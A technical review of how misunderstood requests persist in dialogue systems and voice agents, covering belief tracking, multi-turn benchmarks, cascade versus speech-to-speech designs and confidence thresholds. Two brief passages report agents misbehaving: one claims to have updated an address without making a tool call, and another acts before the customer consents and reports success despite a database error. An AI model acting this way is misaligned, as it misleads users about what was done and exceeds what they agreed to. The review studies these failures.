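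The system then asked for the date again, correctly recognised "the tenth of August" and offered a Korean Airlines flight to Seoul. The caller said, "my destination is Birmingham". This time the recogniser returned "flight destination mr weekend", with high confidence only in "weekend". The system moved the trip to Saturday, August 12, and offered another flight to Seoul.

Judging by what the system said, its dialogue state changed as follows:

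| Slot | What the caller wanted | After "Huntsville" | After the first correction | After the date | After the second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Huntsville, then Birmingham | Seoul | Seoul | Seoul | Seoul |
| Time of day | Not stated | Empty | Afternoon | Afternoon | Afternoon |
| Date | August 10 | Empty | Empty | August 10 | August 12 |

Neither correction changed the destination, and each put an unwanted value into another slot. By the end, the state had three wrong values instead of one. All three were valid, so no output constraint would have caught them. Bohus argues that the garbled reply to "traveling to Seoul" should at least have lowered the system's confidence in Seoul.

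In the Communicator corpus, 32% of utterances led to a misunderstanding or a non-understanding, and 66% of sessions had at least one. In 40% of those sessions, or 26% of all sessions, the conversation broke down and the caller never completed the task.

These figures also suggest that errors clustered in particular calls. If each utterance had independently carried a 32% risk, a session of just three utterances would have had a 69% chance of an error, and planning a flight normally takes more than three. Difficult accents and poor telephone lines could cause this clustering, but so could callers' attempts to correct earlier errors. Bohus cites studies of other systems in which recognisers were two to three times as likely to get a correction wrong as any other utterance, because frustrated callers change how they speak.

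Speech recognisers have improved greatly since then, but a misheard value can still persist into later turns, as it did when the SpeechGym agent kept repeating a failed database call.

### How many errors a tracker inherits

Kim and colleagues directly measured how much carried-over mistakes hurt the 2019 tracker, using MultiWOZ 2.1, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations about hotels, trains and similar services. The tracker's joint goal accuracy was 53.01% when it used its own previous state and 81.00% when the researchers gave it the true previous state before each turn. The share of wrong turns was therefore 2.47 times as high (46.99% against 19.00%) when the tracker relied on its own previous state.

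The training method probably contributed to this. During training, the tracker always received the true previous state, so it was never trained to repair a wrong one. The training data also contained nearly 1.6 million examples of carrying a value over but only 1,224 of deleting one. On the test set, the tracker almost always kept requirements that users had withdrawn. Its F1 score for deletion, which combines the share of needed deletions it made with the share of its deletions that were correct, was 2.86 out of 100.

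Most of the model's errors came from picking the wrong operation rather than filling in the wrong value. It scored 89.85% when given the right operations at every turn, even though it still used its own previous state, but only 56.37% when given the right values and left to choose the operations itself.

*Diable* (Lesci, Fujinuma and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with a tracker that stores the state as a table and writes commands to insert or delete rows. Giving the tracker the true previous state instead of its own raised accuracy from 53.91% to 80.65% on MultiWOZ 2.1, and from 70.03% to 90.14% on version 2.4, which has cleaner labels. Noisy labels don't explain the effect, because even on version 2.4 the tracker's error rate was three times as high with its own previous state (29.97%) as with the true one (9.86%).

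*Diable* also shows that a constraint on form would have helped little. The tracker could write anything, including slots that did not exist, but such invalid output made up less than 2% of its mistakes. Using the schema to filter out invalid slots improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. More than 60% of the mistakes were either missed slots, where the tracker did not record something the user asked for, or wrong values in the right slot. Lesci and colleagues expect constraints to help more with larger schemas and more varied conversations.

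### Keeping several possibilities open

These trackers commit to one value per slot. The main alternative, developed for noisy telephone speech, was to keep a probability for every possible state. Williams (2010) explains in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that recognition errors are "impossible to detect reliably", so a system can never be certain what the user wants. The usual framework was the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden.

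The set of probabilities is called a belief. If the user's goal stays the same throughout the conversation, the tracker updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

new b(s) = P(o | s) · b(s) / Z

Here b(s) is the probability, before the turn, that the user wants s. The recogniser's result is o, and P(o | s) is the probability of getting that result if the user wants s. Z is the sum of P(o | s) · b(s) over all possible goals, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A fuller version allows for the user changing their mind between turns.

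Suppose a caller wants a room on Thursday, and the system starts with a probability of 0.20 for each weekday. The recogniser returns "Tuesday". The chance of that result is 0.70 if the caller wants Tuesday, 0.20 if they want Thursday (the words sound alike), and 0.02 for each other day. Multiplying each day's starting probability by its chance of producing that result, then dividing by the sum of these products, gives 0.73 for Tuesday and 0.21 for Thursday.

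The system offers rooms for Tuesday, the caller objects, and the recogniser returns "Thursday". The chance of this is 0.70 if the caller wants Thursday and 0.02 for each other day except Tuesday. It is 0.10 if they want Tuesday, since they would have had no reason to name another day. Thursday is now the most likely day, with a probability of 0.66. The last column shows the probabilities if the recogniser instead returns "Tuesday" again, with the same chances as the first time.

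| Day the caller wants | At the start | After "Tuesday" | After "Tuesday", then "Thursday" | After "Tuesday" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Monday, Wednesday or Friday | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The belief recovers in the first case because Thursday kept some probability after the first mistake. In the second case, the tracker becomes more certain of the wrong day. The rule treats each result as independent evidence, but a recogniser that gets a caller's "Thursday" wrong once may well do so again for the same reason. The rule also cannot recover a goal that is missing from the list. For example, a belief over the cities in the Communicator's vocabulary would have given Huntsville zero probability.

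Williams reports that early tests on "toy" systems showed a benefit from this approach, and *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) credits it with making systems more robust to recogniser errors. But ten slots with ten possible values each give ten billion states, and updating them all after every turn is impractical. *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* (Young, Schatzmann and colleagues) made the calculation more manageable by grouping states the system did not yet need to tell apart. According to Jacqmin and colleagues, such systems still needed simplifying assumptions about which variables were independent, and researchers gradually replaced these systems with trackers that learn to predict the state directly from labelled conversations.

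### Conversation history as the state

A language-model agent often has no separate dialogue state. Its record of what the user wants is the conversation history, which contains the user's messages and the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results. The model rereads this history before each response. That should make errors easier to repair than they were for the 2019 tracker, because the history keeps the user's original words. But it also keeps the model's misreadings, even after the user corrects them.

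In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) split 600 complete instructions into short facts, and a simulated user revealed at most one fact per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

One task was to write tool calls for requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The middle column below gives results when the model received all the pieces of a request as a list in one message.

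| Correct tool calls | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 98.5% | 98.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 97.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |

The pieces contained everything the models needed, so the loss came from receiving them gradually. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those answers even after the user supplied the real details. Such an assumption is much like a slot value the user never gave.

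A further test separates the effect of the history from the effect of missing information. At the end of each conversation, the simulated user repeated all the facts in one message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1% to 76.6%. Giving the same list at the start of a new conversation produced 90.9%. The model had the full request both times, so the earlier turns probably account for most of the 14-point difference. Repeating the known facts at every turn, which a real application could do, raised the average to only 65.3%.

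These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. The Decoder reported in February 2026, in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, that Laban's team had repeated the tests on newer models and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Training can reduce the loss further. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to wait for the whole request and then answer as it would have in a single turn. Its accuracy on split requests rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

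### Mistakes that survive a correction

In those conversations, the user added facts but did not contradict earlier ones. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested explicit corrections, by giving models a problem with wrong details and then correcting the details one at a time. The models often kept to their earlier reasoning anyway. On problems the models could usually solve in one turn, GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier responses rather than a new mistake in the last turn. The exact share depends on GPT-4o's judgement, but the models also seem to have reused earlier material whether it was good or bad, since their final answers resembled the previous response about as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones.

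*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) comes closest to repeating the 2019 experiment on language models. It placed errors in a model's history at different rates and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the error rate in the history rose, and larger models were no less affected.

One possible mechanism is imitation. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, and Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents treat their own previous responses as such examples. This would explain why deleting those responses can help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that removing the model's past replies restores part of the accuracy lost when the user reveals a maths problem in pieces.

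A model can recognise a mistake and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models an incorrect draft solution to a number puzzle and looked only at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The new answers still tended to resemble the draft in structure. Models in the Nemotron family handled the incorrect drafts better, and some performed better with one than without.

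### How often agents recover

If each step of a task is right 99% of the time and nothing repairs a mistake, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from this baseline and argues that survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. Suppose each turn introduces an error into 5% of the conversations whose state is still correct. With no repair, 40% of conversations contain an error after ten turns. If the agent also repairs half of its wrong states each turn, the share levels off at about 9%.

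Agents often fail to recover from a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of that clustering may reflect hard stretches of a task, but earlier mistakes also seem to cause later ones. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, and most of them resulted from an earlier fault in reasoning or planning. An output constraint could have blocked some of those actions without correcting the fault that caused them.

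Recovering from only some errors may not be enough for an agent to complete its task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably produce more full recoveries, so the comparison can't show how much recovery itself contributed.

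These were mostly long technical tasks, where a program's output can reveal a mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that programming agents often recovered without noticing their own errors, because error messages and test results put them back on track. A room-booking agent that misreads a date gets no such feedback.

### Locating the misreading afterwards

A user's rejection of a result shows that something is wrong but not which turn caused it. To find the mistake, *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) reintroduces a probability distribution over possible requests. In its example, a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the agent records the opposite, so every flight it then suggests leaves too early. The paper's method, Loci, keeps a list of the restrictions the agent has recorded. After a rejection, it calculates the probability that each possible flight is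 the one the user wants, allowing for the chance that some restrictions are wrong. The probability that a restriction is wrong is the total probability of the flights it rules out. Depending on that probability, Loci keeps the restriction, checks it with the user or drops it.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on MultiWOZ 2.4 with deliberately inserted errors. The restriction that Loci ranked most suspicious was wrong in 75.8% of cases, compared with 65.5% for the best simpler method. Recovery took an average of 2.63 further exchanges, compared with 3.17 for starting again. In guessing games where a language model made its own mistakes, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than the best alternative.

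Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had made the mistakes, was also asked to pick out the faulty turns. Using Loci's ranking instead reduced the effort of recovery by 41.1%. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and a stronger model might diagnose its own mistakes better. Loci also needs a finite list that includes the true request, and it assumes that the user's goal stays fixed. The Communicator's caller, who switched from Huntsville to Birmingham halfway through, would have broken both conditions.

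## Whether a single speech model avoids the problem

One objection to comparing modern agents with older dialogue systems is that the older systems' pipeline caused their errors. The recogniser passed on a set of words, and no later stage could check them against the audio. A speech-to-speech model takes in the audio and produces the tool call itself, so it doesn't rely on a transcript that could be wrong.

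A single speech model can still mishear. SpeechGym's agent, a speech-to-speech model, misheard values in 32% of its spoken runs. But SpeechGym did not test a cascade, so its result doesn't establish whether merging the stages makes errors rarer. Researchers were already comparing the two designs in 2023 on the narrower task of tracking the dialogue state from speech, while tests from 2026 cover whole phone calls in which the agent has to use tools.

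### What a transcript loses and what it preserves

A transcript doesn't show how close "fifty" sounded to "fifteen". According to *EVA-Bench*, it can also lose intonation, background noise and the characteristics of the speaker's voice. These can affect which action is right. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, point out that an agent can understand a command and choose the correct tool, but still be wrong to act because the command came from a bystander.

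A speech-to-speech model receives all of this information but may not use it. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three such agents ignored sounds that called for no response, such as a cough, an "mm-hmm" or a "hold on" meant for someone else. xAI's agent ignored 57% of them and Google's 54%, but OpenAI's ignored only 6%.

The main drawback of merging the stages is that errors become harder to trace. Suppose a package has gone to 50 Oak Street instead of number 15. In a cascade, the developer can check the transcript. If it contains "fifty", the recogniser made the mistake, and if it contains "fifteen", the language model did. With a speech-to-speech model, the developer has only the recording and the tool call, and can't tell from these whether the model misrecognised the number or recognised it correctly and then wrote the wrong one.

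Running a separate recogniser on the recording does not show how the agent interpreted the speech. The transcript shows only that recogniser's interpretation, which may contain mistakes. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* (2026) warns that transcripts can alter words or omit details, and introduces tools that evaluate the recording directly. These tools give a fuller record of what the caller said, but they can't show how the agent interpreted it either.

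A cascade also lets the developer replace one component. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared two recognisers on 300 recordings of workplace speech. Both had word error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87.31% of exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other 78.81%. A developer could switch to the better recogniser and keep the same language model, whereas improving recognition in a speech-to-speech model means retraining or replacing the whole model.

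### The same tasks by text and by voice

Ray and colleagues gave 278 customer service tasks from an existing text benchmark to text agents and to three speech-to-speech agents. The tools, databases and company policies stayed the same. In the voice version, a language model with a synthetic voice played the caller. An agent succeeded if it left the database in the correct state and told the caller what it was supposed to.

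The clean condition used American accents and telephone-quality audio. The realistic condition added background noise, other accents, gaps in the audio and interruptions.

| Tasks completed | Retail, clean | Airline, clean | Telecom, clean | All, clean | All, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% | – |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% | – |
| xAI, voice | 48% | 46% | 58% | 51% | 38% |
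| OpenAI, voice | 71% | 48% | 28% | 49% | 35% |
| Google, voice | 45% | 28% | 20% | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 and the voice agents differ in reasoning time as well as in speech. GPT-5 could reason for as long as it needed before replying, while a voice agent has to answer before the caller loses patience. GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, scored only 3 points higher than the best voice agent did in clean audio. On the telecom tasks, xAI's voice agent beat GPT-4.1 by 24 points. Much of the gap between 85% and 51% therefore probably comes from weaker reasoning rather than mishearing.

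The retail tasks are a better test of hearing because they rely heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, and because the two text models scored almost the same on them. OpenAI's voice agent came within 5 points of GPT-4.1 on these tasks in clean audio, but its score fell from 71% to 45% in the realistic condition.

Two reviewers labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls from two groups of tasks. The first group contained tasks that text models completed but most voice agents failed in clean audio. The second contained tasks that most voice agents completed in clean audio but failed in realistic audio. The reviewers attributed 79% of the failures in the first group and 90% in the second to the agent's behaviour.

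Those percentages do not mean that hearing was a minor problem. The reviewers were deciding whether the agent or the simulated caller had made the mistake, so they counted mishearing as agent behaviour. The full breakdown is more informative:

| First critical error | Failed in clean audio | Failed only in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned incorrectly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
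| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent stopped responding or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total failed calls | 43 | 48 |

The first error was mishearing in 26 of the 91 calls and faulty reasoning in 29. Both groups exclude tasks that were too hard even under easier conditions, so reasoning errors probably make up a larger share of all failures.

The most common obstacle was checking the caller's identity. The agents had instructions to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter, but they still got some wrong, which blocked every later step. The cascade in EVA-Bench often failed to authenticate callers in much the same way, but these agents had no transcript between the caller and the model.

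One agent told a caller, "I've updated your shipping address", without making a tool call. A constraint on tool calls cannot catch this because there is no call to check. The caller would hang up believing the order was going to the new address.

### Higher scores later in 2026

These results are already out of date. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its summary *𝜏-voice* that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. The last 29 points of that rise came from a new xAI model that reasons before it acts. This supports the view that weak reasoning caused much of the earlier gap, although the new model may also recognize speech better.

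Riley (2026) reports in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* that by October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had the top score, 74.5%, in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Grok Voice 3.0, from the company formerly called xAI, scored 71.6%. These figures may not be directly comparable with Sierra's. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Artificial Analysis gave 52.1% to the Grok model that Sierra lists at 67%. By Artificial Analysis's figures, the best score has risen by about 22 points since that article.

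The leading system used two models during the test, with GPT-Live-1 handling the conversation and GPT-6 Astra doing the reasoning. Splitting the work brings back a handover between components, and GPT-Live-1 could pass anything it mishears to Astra as a fact. Grok Voice 3.0 was only 2.9 points behind, so the result doesn't show that splitting the work is better.

About a quarter of the tasks still failed, and it is unclear from the scores how many of those failures began with a mishearing. Ray and Barres found that speech-to-speech models had trouble with exact values earlier in the year.

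### Cascades and speech-to-speech models on the same calls

EVA-Bench allows a more direct comparison of the two designs. It tested seven cascades, three speech-to-speech models and two hybrids, in which a model takes in audio but a separate component speaks its replies. Each system handled 213 simulated calls about airline bookings, healthcare staffing services and IT support, five times each. The table summarises the published results for each design.

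| | Tasks completed, range | Tasks completed, mean | Faithfulness, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cascades | 34–74% | 51% | 0.48 |
| Three speech-to-speech models | 35–74% | 52% | 0.24 |
| Two hybrids | 47–67% | 57% | 0.37 |

Faithfulness is a score from 0 to 1 for whether the agent kept to its instructions, the company's policies, the results of its tools and what the caller said. An agent can complete a task and still score badly, for instance by misstating a fee.

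The best speech-to-speech model and the best cascade each completed 74% of tasks. If merging the stages removed most errors, the speech-to-speech models should have done far better than the cascades. Results varied much more within each design than between the two, so a developer's choice of model mattered more than the choice of design. The test included only three speech-to-speech models, so the averages could easily change as new ones appear. Riley reports that Grok Voice 3.0 now leads the benchmark with 74% accuracy. The best accuracy score in the original study was 50.4%, for a cascade, though the two figures may not use exactly the same measure.

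Transcription was important for the cascades. The researchers measured how often each cascade correctly transcribed key details, such as confirmation codes, names and dates. Across the seven cascades, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Cascades that got fewer than 70% of the details right completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

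The correlation comes from only seven systems. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated by the standard method, is about 0.59 to 0.99, so the relationship is probably real but may be much weaker than 0.93. The systems also used different language models, and developers may pair good recognisers with good models. Of two cascades that used the Nova-3 recogniser, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%. They also used different speech synthesis, but the language model is the more likely reason for a gap that large.

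Merging the stages seems to help most when the audio is poor. When the caller had a French accent and there was coffee shop noise, the cascades' task completion fell by an average of 19 points, while the speech-to-speech models' average stayed within 5 points of its original level. The accent alone lowered the cascades' scores by 10 points but did not significantly reduce any speech-to-speech model's accuracy. This is the best evidence for the objection, because it suggests that these models can use information in the sound that a transcript leaves out.

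But not every speech-to-speech model handles accents well. When Ray and colleagues added a range of accents to otherwise clean retail calls, xAI's agent fell from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, while Google's lost only one point. EVA-Bench used a single French-accented voice, so its result may not hold for other voices. Both studies used synthetic voices, which may not match how people with those accents speak.

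The speech-to-speech models were most clearly worse at following company policy. On average, the share of their conversations with a flagged violation was 24.6 percentage points higher than for the other systems. EVA-Bench calls this comparison potentially confounded, because speech-to-speech models reached the end of more conversations and so had more opportunities to break a rule. For example, an agent that gets stuck at the identity check has no chance to issue an unauthorised refund.

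Comparing systems that complete a similar share of tasks avoids some of this problem. The best speech-to-speech model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, completed almost the same share as the best cascade, but it scored 0.36 for faithfulness and the cascade scored 0.46. That gap is much smaller than the gap between the two designs' averages.

The scoring method may explain some of the rest. EVA-Bench scores the language model in a cascade against the transcript it received, but scores a speech-to-speech model against what the caller meant to say. If both systems mishear "fifteen" as "fifty" and act on it, the error lowers only the speech-to-speech model's faithfulness score. This method is reasonable for attributing errors within a cascade, but it makes faithfulness scores hard to compare across designs.

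### Errors that remain when the words are correct

A likely reason for the similar results is that many errors happen after the agent has the right words. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) isolated these errors by giving language models the text that a recogniser would produce and simulating the rest of the call. A second language model played the caller, and a simulated database responded to the arguments that the agent actually sent.

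In some calls, the software deliberately garbled a word or split a sentence into several messages. It stored the caller's intended words, the text the agent received, the resulting tool call and the database's response as separate records. If the intended text has 15 and the received text has 50, the simulated speech recognition caused the error. If both have 15 and the tool call has 50, the language model caused it.

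Mishra and colleagues describe a call in which both kinds of error occur. A customer wants to move a delivery, and the recogniser gets a digit of the tracking number wrong. The agent selects the right tool but uses the wrong number, and sends the request before the customer has agreed to the new date. The database returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that everything is confirmed. Perfect recognition would have given the agent the right tracking number, but the agent would still have acted without consent. A schema would have accepted the call with either number.

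The researchers tested seven language models on 490 scenarios in seven languages. The table gives the range for six of the models and leaves out the seventh, which was much weaker.

| Part of the task | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|
| Calling the right tools | 82.3–88.7% |
| Giving the right argument values | 64.9–78.1% |
| Reaching the result the caller wanted | 42.4–73.3% |

Most of the wrong values can't be due to mishearing, because only 53 of the scenarios included planned damage to the caller's words, and 43 of those only split a sentence. A speech-to-speech model that recognized every word correctly could make the same mistakes. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting where possible, so some would probably do better with more reasoning. Other language models judged part of the performance, and the researchers have not yet compared those judgements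 with human ratings. The argument scores are more reliable because ordinary code checked them.

*MTVA-Bench* does not calculate what share of failures comes from the language model. A developer could estimate this by running the same requests with perfect transcripts and with real ones. Wang, Su and Xiong did this with a small model in their test of misheard words, and their results imply that perfect transcripts would have removed only about a third of the model's failures.

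Speech-to-speech models can also select tools much more reliably than they get the full calls right. Negi and colleagues examined the published results for NemotronLabs VoiceChat, an open speech-to-speech model. Its F1 score for selecting tools, which gives credit for partly correct selections, was 82.5%, but it produced exactly the right set of calls, including every argument, in only 33.0% of cases.

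The gap between the two figures reflects more than wrong arguments. A model that calls only two of the three tools a request needs can still get a good F1 score, but it fails the exact test. The results also don't separate values the model misheard from values it heard correctly and then got wrong. In a cascade, the transcripts would have helped to distinguish them.

VoiceChat's results come from comparing its calls with reference answers, without checking what they would do to a real system. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluation studies checked the state of an outside system or a record of the actions carried out. Of the 21 benchmarks that tested whether agents achieved the right outcome, only 5 used real human speech. The simulated callers in τ-Voice never forget a detail and are more patient than real people, so agents of either design may do worse with real callers.

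## Confidence scores and the decision to act or ask

An agent that could identify its doubtful interpretations could check those with the user and act on the rest. Older dialogue systems tried to do this with confidence scores, usually numbers between 0 and 1. An agent built on a language model can try this too, but it needs a score that is lower when it has misread the request.

### Scores in the older systems

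The speech recogniser was the obvious source of a confidence score. In the CMU Communicator, the recogniser marked each word as high confidence or not. But a recogniser's confidence in its words doesn't show whether they make sense in the conversation. In one call, the system asked for the caller's full name and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system then asked whether the caller meant Athens, Georgia, or Athens, Greece, even though it had asked for a name.

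In *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation in the CMU Communicator*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2002) trained classifiers to predict whether the system had understood an utterance correctly, using 12 features from the recogniser, the language understanding component and the dialogue manager. They labelled the utterances by comparing the system's interpretations of recorded calls with human transcripts. The classifiers made significantly fewer mistakes than the system's previous simple rule, which flagged an utterance when the language understanding component could interpret little of it.

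RoomLine also gave each utterance a score. These examples from Bohus show how unreliable the scores could be:

| What the caller said | What the system understood | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two to four p.m." | 2 to 4 p.m. | Yes | 0.88 |
| "next Thursday" | Next Tuesday | No | 0.68 |
| "guest user" | Next Tuesday | No | 0.51 |
| A request for a room for forty people with a network connection and a projector | The same | Yes | 0.14 |
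| "next Thursday noon to two" | Tomorrow at one | No | 0.11 |

### The rejection threshold

A rejection threshold is the score below which a system discards its interpretation and asks again. RoomLine's threshold was 0.3 in the study that Bohus analysed. In the table, that threshold catches the last error but also discards a correct request and misses both false Tuesdays. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught all three errors but discarded many more correct interpretations in other calls.

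Raising the confidence threshold turns misunderstandings into non-understandings. At a threshold of 0, the system accepts every interpretation it produces, including the wrong ones. At 1, it rejects every utterance, so it has no misunderstandings, but the caller can't accomplish anything.

RoomLine avoided some misunderstandings by rejecting interpretations, but this raised non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns. Out of 1,000 turns, it rejected 71 interpretations, of which about 42 were wrong and 29 were right. It therefore avoided about 42 misunderstandings but added 71 non-understandings, which is worthwhile only if a misunderstanding is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a non-understanding (71/42).

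Developers rarely knew that ratio. According to Bohus, many picked an arbitrary threshold or assumed that a misunderstanding was equally or twice as harmful. In the manual for its commercial recogniser, Nuance gave a default threshold of 45 out of 100 and strongly advised against changing it.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 25% of predictions with a probability of about 25% should be correct (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025, *MICE for CATs*). Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

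A calibrated score can still be useless. If a system is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every request, its calibration error is zero, but nobody can use the score to identify which 30% of its answers are wrong. The score also needs to rank right answers above wrong ones. Ranking is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

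### A rule for acting

Suppose an agent's interpretation is right with probability p. A wrong action costs C_wrong. A question costs C_ask, which includes the user's time, and for simplicity it always settles the matter, although real users sometimes miss or misread such questions. If the agent acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_wrong. Acting is cheaper than asking when

(1 − p) · C_wrong < C_ask

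which rearranges to

p > 1 − C_ask / C_wrong

If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act only when p, the probability that the action is correct, is above 0.95. If the user can easily undo the action, so that a mistake is only twice as bad as asking, the threshold falls to 0.5. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99.

The rule works only if the score is calibrated at the point where the agent uses it. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1, a wrong action carries a penalty of 20, and the agent reports a confidence of 0.97. The expected penalty for acting is then 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the agent acts. If it is right in only 85% of such cases, the average penalty for acting is 0.15 × 20 = 3, three times the penalty for asking. The developer chose the correct threshold, but the inflated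 score made the agent act when it should have asked.

High thresholds are also hard to check. In 100 test requests, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes about one mistake, and one that is right 97% of the time makes about three. With a threshold of 0.98, the first should act and the second should ask, but the developer would need far more than 100 requests to tell them apart reliably.

### Estimating the costs from recorded calls

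Bohus estimated the costs of errors from their relationship with the outcome of each call. For 411 RoomLine calls, of which 81% succeeded, he calculated the share of turns that were misunderstandings (M) and the share that were non-understandings (N). He then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't:

log(P(success) / P(failure)) = 3.79 − 11.28 · M − 4.36 · N

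If 10% of turns are misunderstandings and another 10% are non-understandings, the formula gives a 90% chance of success. Doubling the non-understandings lowers this to 86%, and doubling the misunderstandings instead lowers it to 75%. By this estimate, a misunderstanding was 2.6 times as harmful as a non-understanding, which is above the break-even ratio of 1.7, so rejection probably helped RoomLine overall.

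By contrast, the coefficients for Let's Go, the bus information system, were −8.17 for misunderstandings and −9.26 for non-understandings, so rejecting an utterance was slightly worse than misunderstanding it. Bohus suggests the likely reason is that Let's Go explicitly confirmed every value, which gave callers an early chance to correct a mistake. RoomLine did not always confirm values, so a wrong date could remain in the dialogue state for longer. How much harm an error does therefore depends on what the system does next, and a developer who adds or removes a confirmation step should reconsider the threshold too.

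These are correlations, as Bohus points out. A bad telephone line could cause both misunderstandings and failed calls, so removing some misunderstandings might improve success less than the formula implies.

### Different thresholds within one conversation

The harm an error did also varied within a call. RoomLine had 71 dialogue states, too many to estimate the harm in each from 449 calls, so Bohus sorted them into three groups by the kind of question the system had just asked. For each group, he counted how many details per turn the system had taken in correctly and incorrectly, and estimated how each count affected success. He then simulated different thresholds on the recorded calls to find the best one for each group.

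The fourth column below shows what the threshold would have been if each score had been a calibrated probability, p, that the detail was right. This threshold follows from the same reasoning as the rule for acting, since the system should accept a detail when p times its benefit exceeds (1 − p) times the harm.

| Question just asked | Benefit of a right detail | Harm of a wrong detail | Threshold with calibrated scores | Best threshold in simulation |
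|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, such as "How may I help you?" | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A specific value, such as a start time | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

A wrong date or time did the most damage, so the system needed a stricter confidence threshold when it asked for one. After a yes-or-no question, most confidence scores were so high that any threshold from 0 to 0.6 gave about the same result.

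For the open question, the best threshold was 0, well below the calibrated one, because it made up for confidence scores that were too low. Callers often answered this question with long requests, and RoomLine gave these low scores even when it had understood them. It wrongly rejected 17.4% of the answers to open questions, compared with about 2% in each of the other groups. Bohus suspects the cause was the training data, which came from earlier callers who were testing the system's limits and whose long requests were usually ones it couldn't handle. The callers in the study had a room to book, and their long requests were mostly reasonable.

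Bohus's model predicted that the new thresholds would raise task success from 82.75% to 87.16%, but he did not test this on new calls. The harm estimates for the first two groups are also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But optimising for shorter calls instead of task success gave the same three thresholds, which makes the pattern more credible.

The threshold does not always matter this much. In the Communicator, Bohus and Rudnicky found that accepting wrong utterances and rejecting right ones traded off almost equally over a wide range of thresholds, so moving the threshold within that range would have changed little.

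### Token probabilities and tool calls

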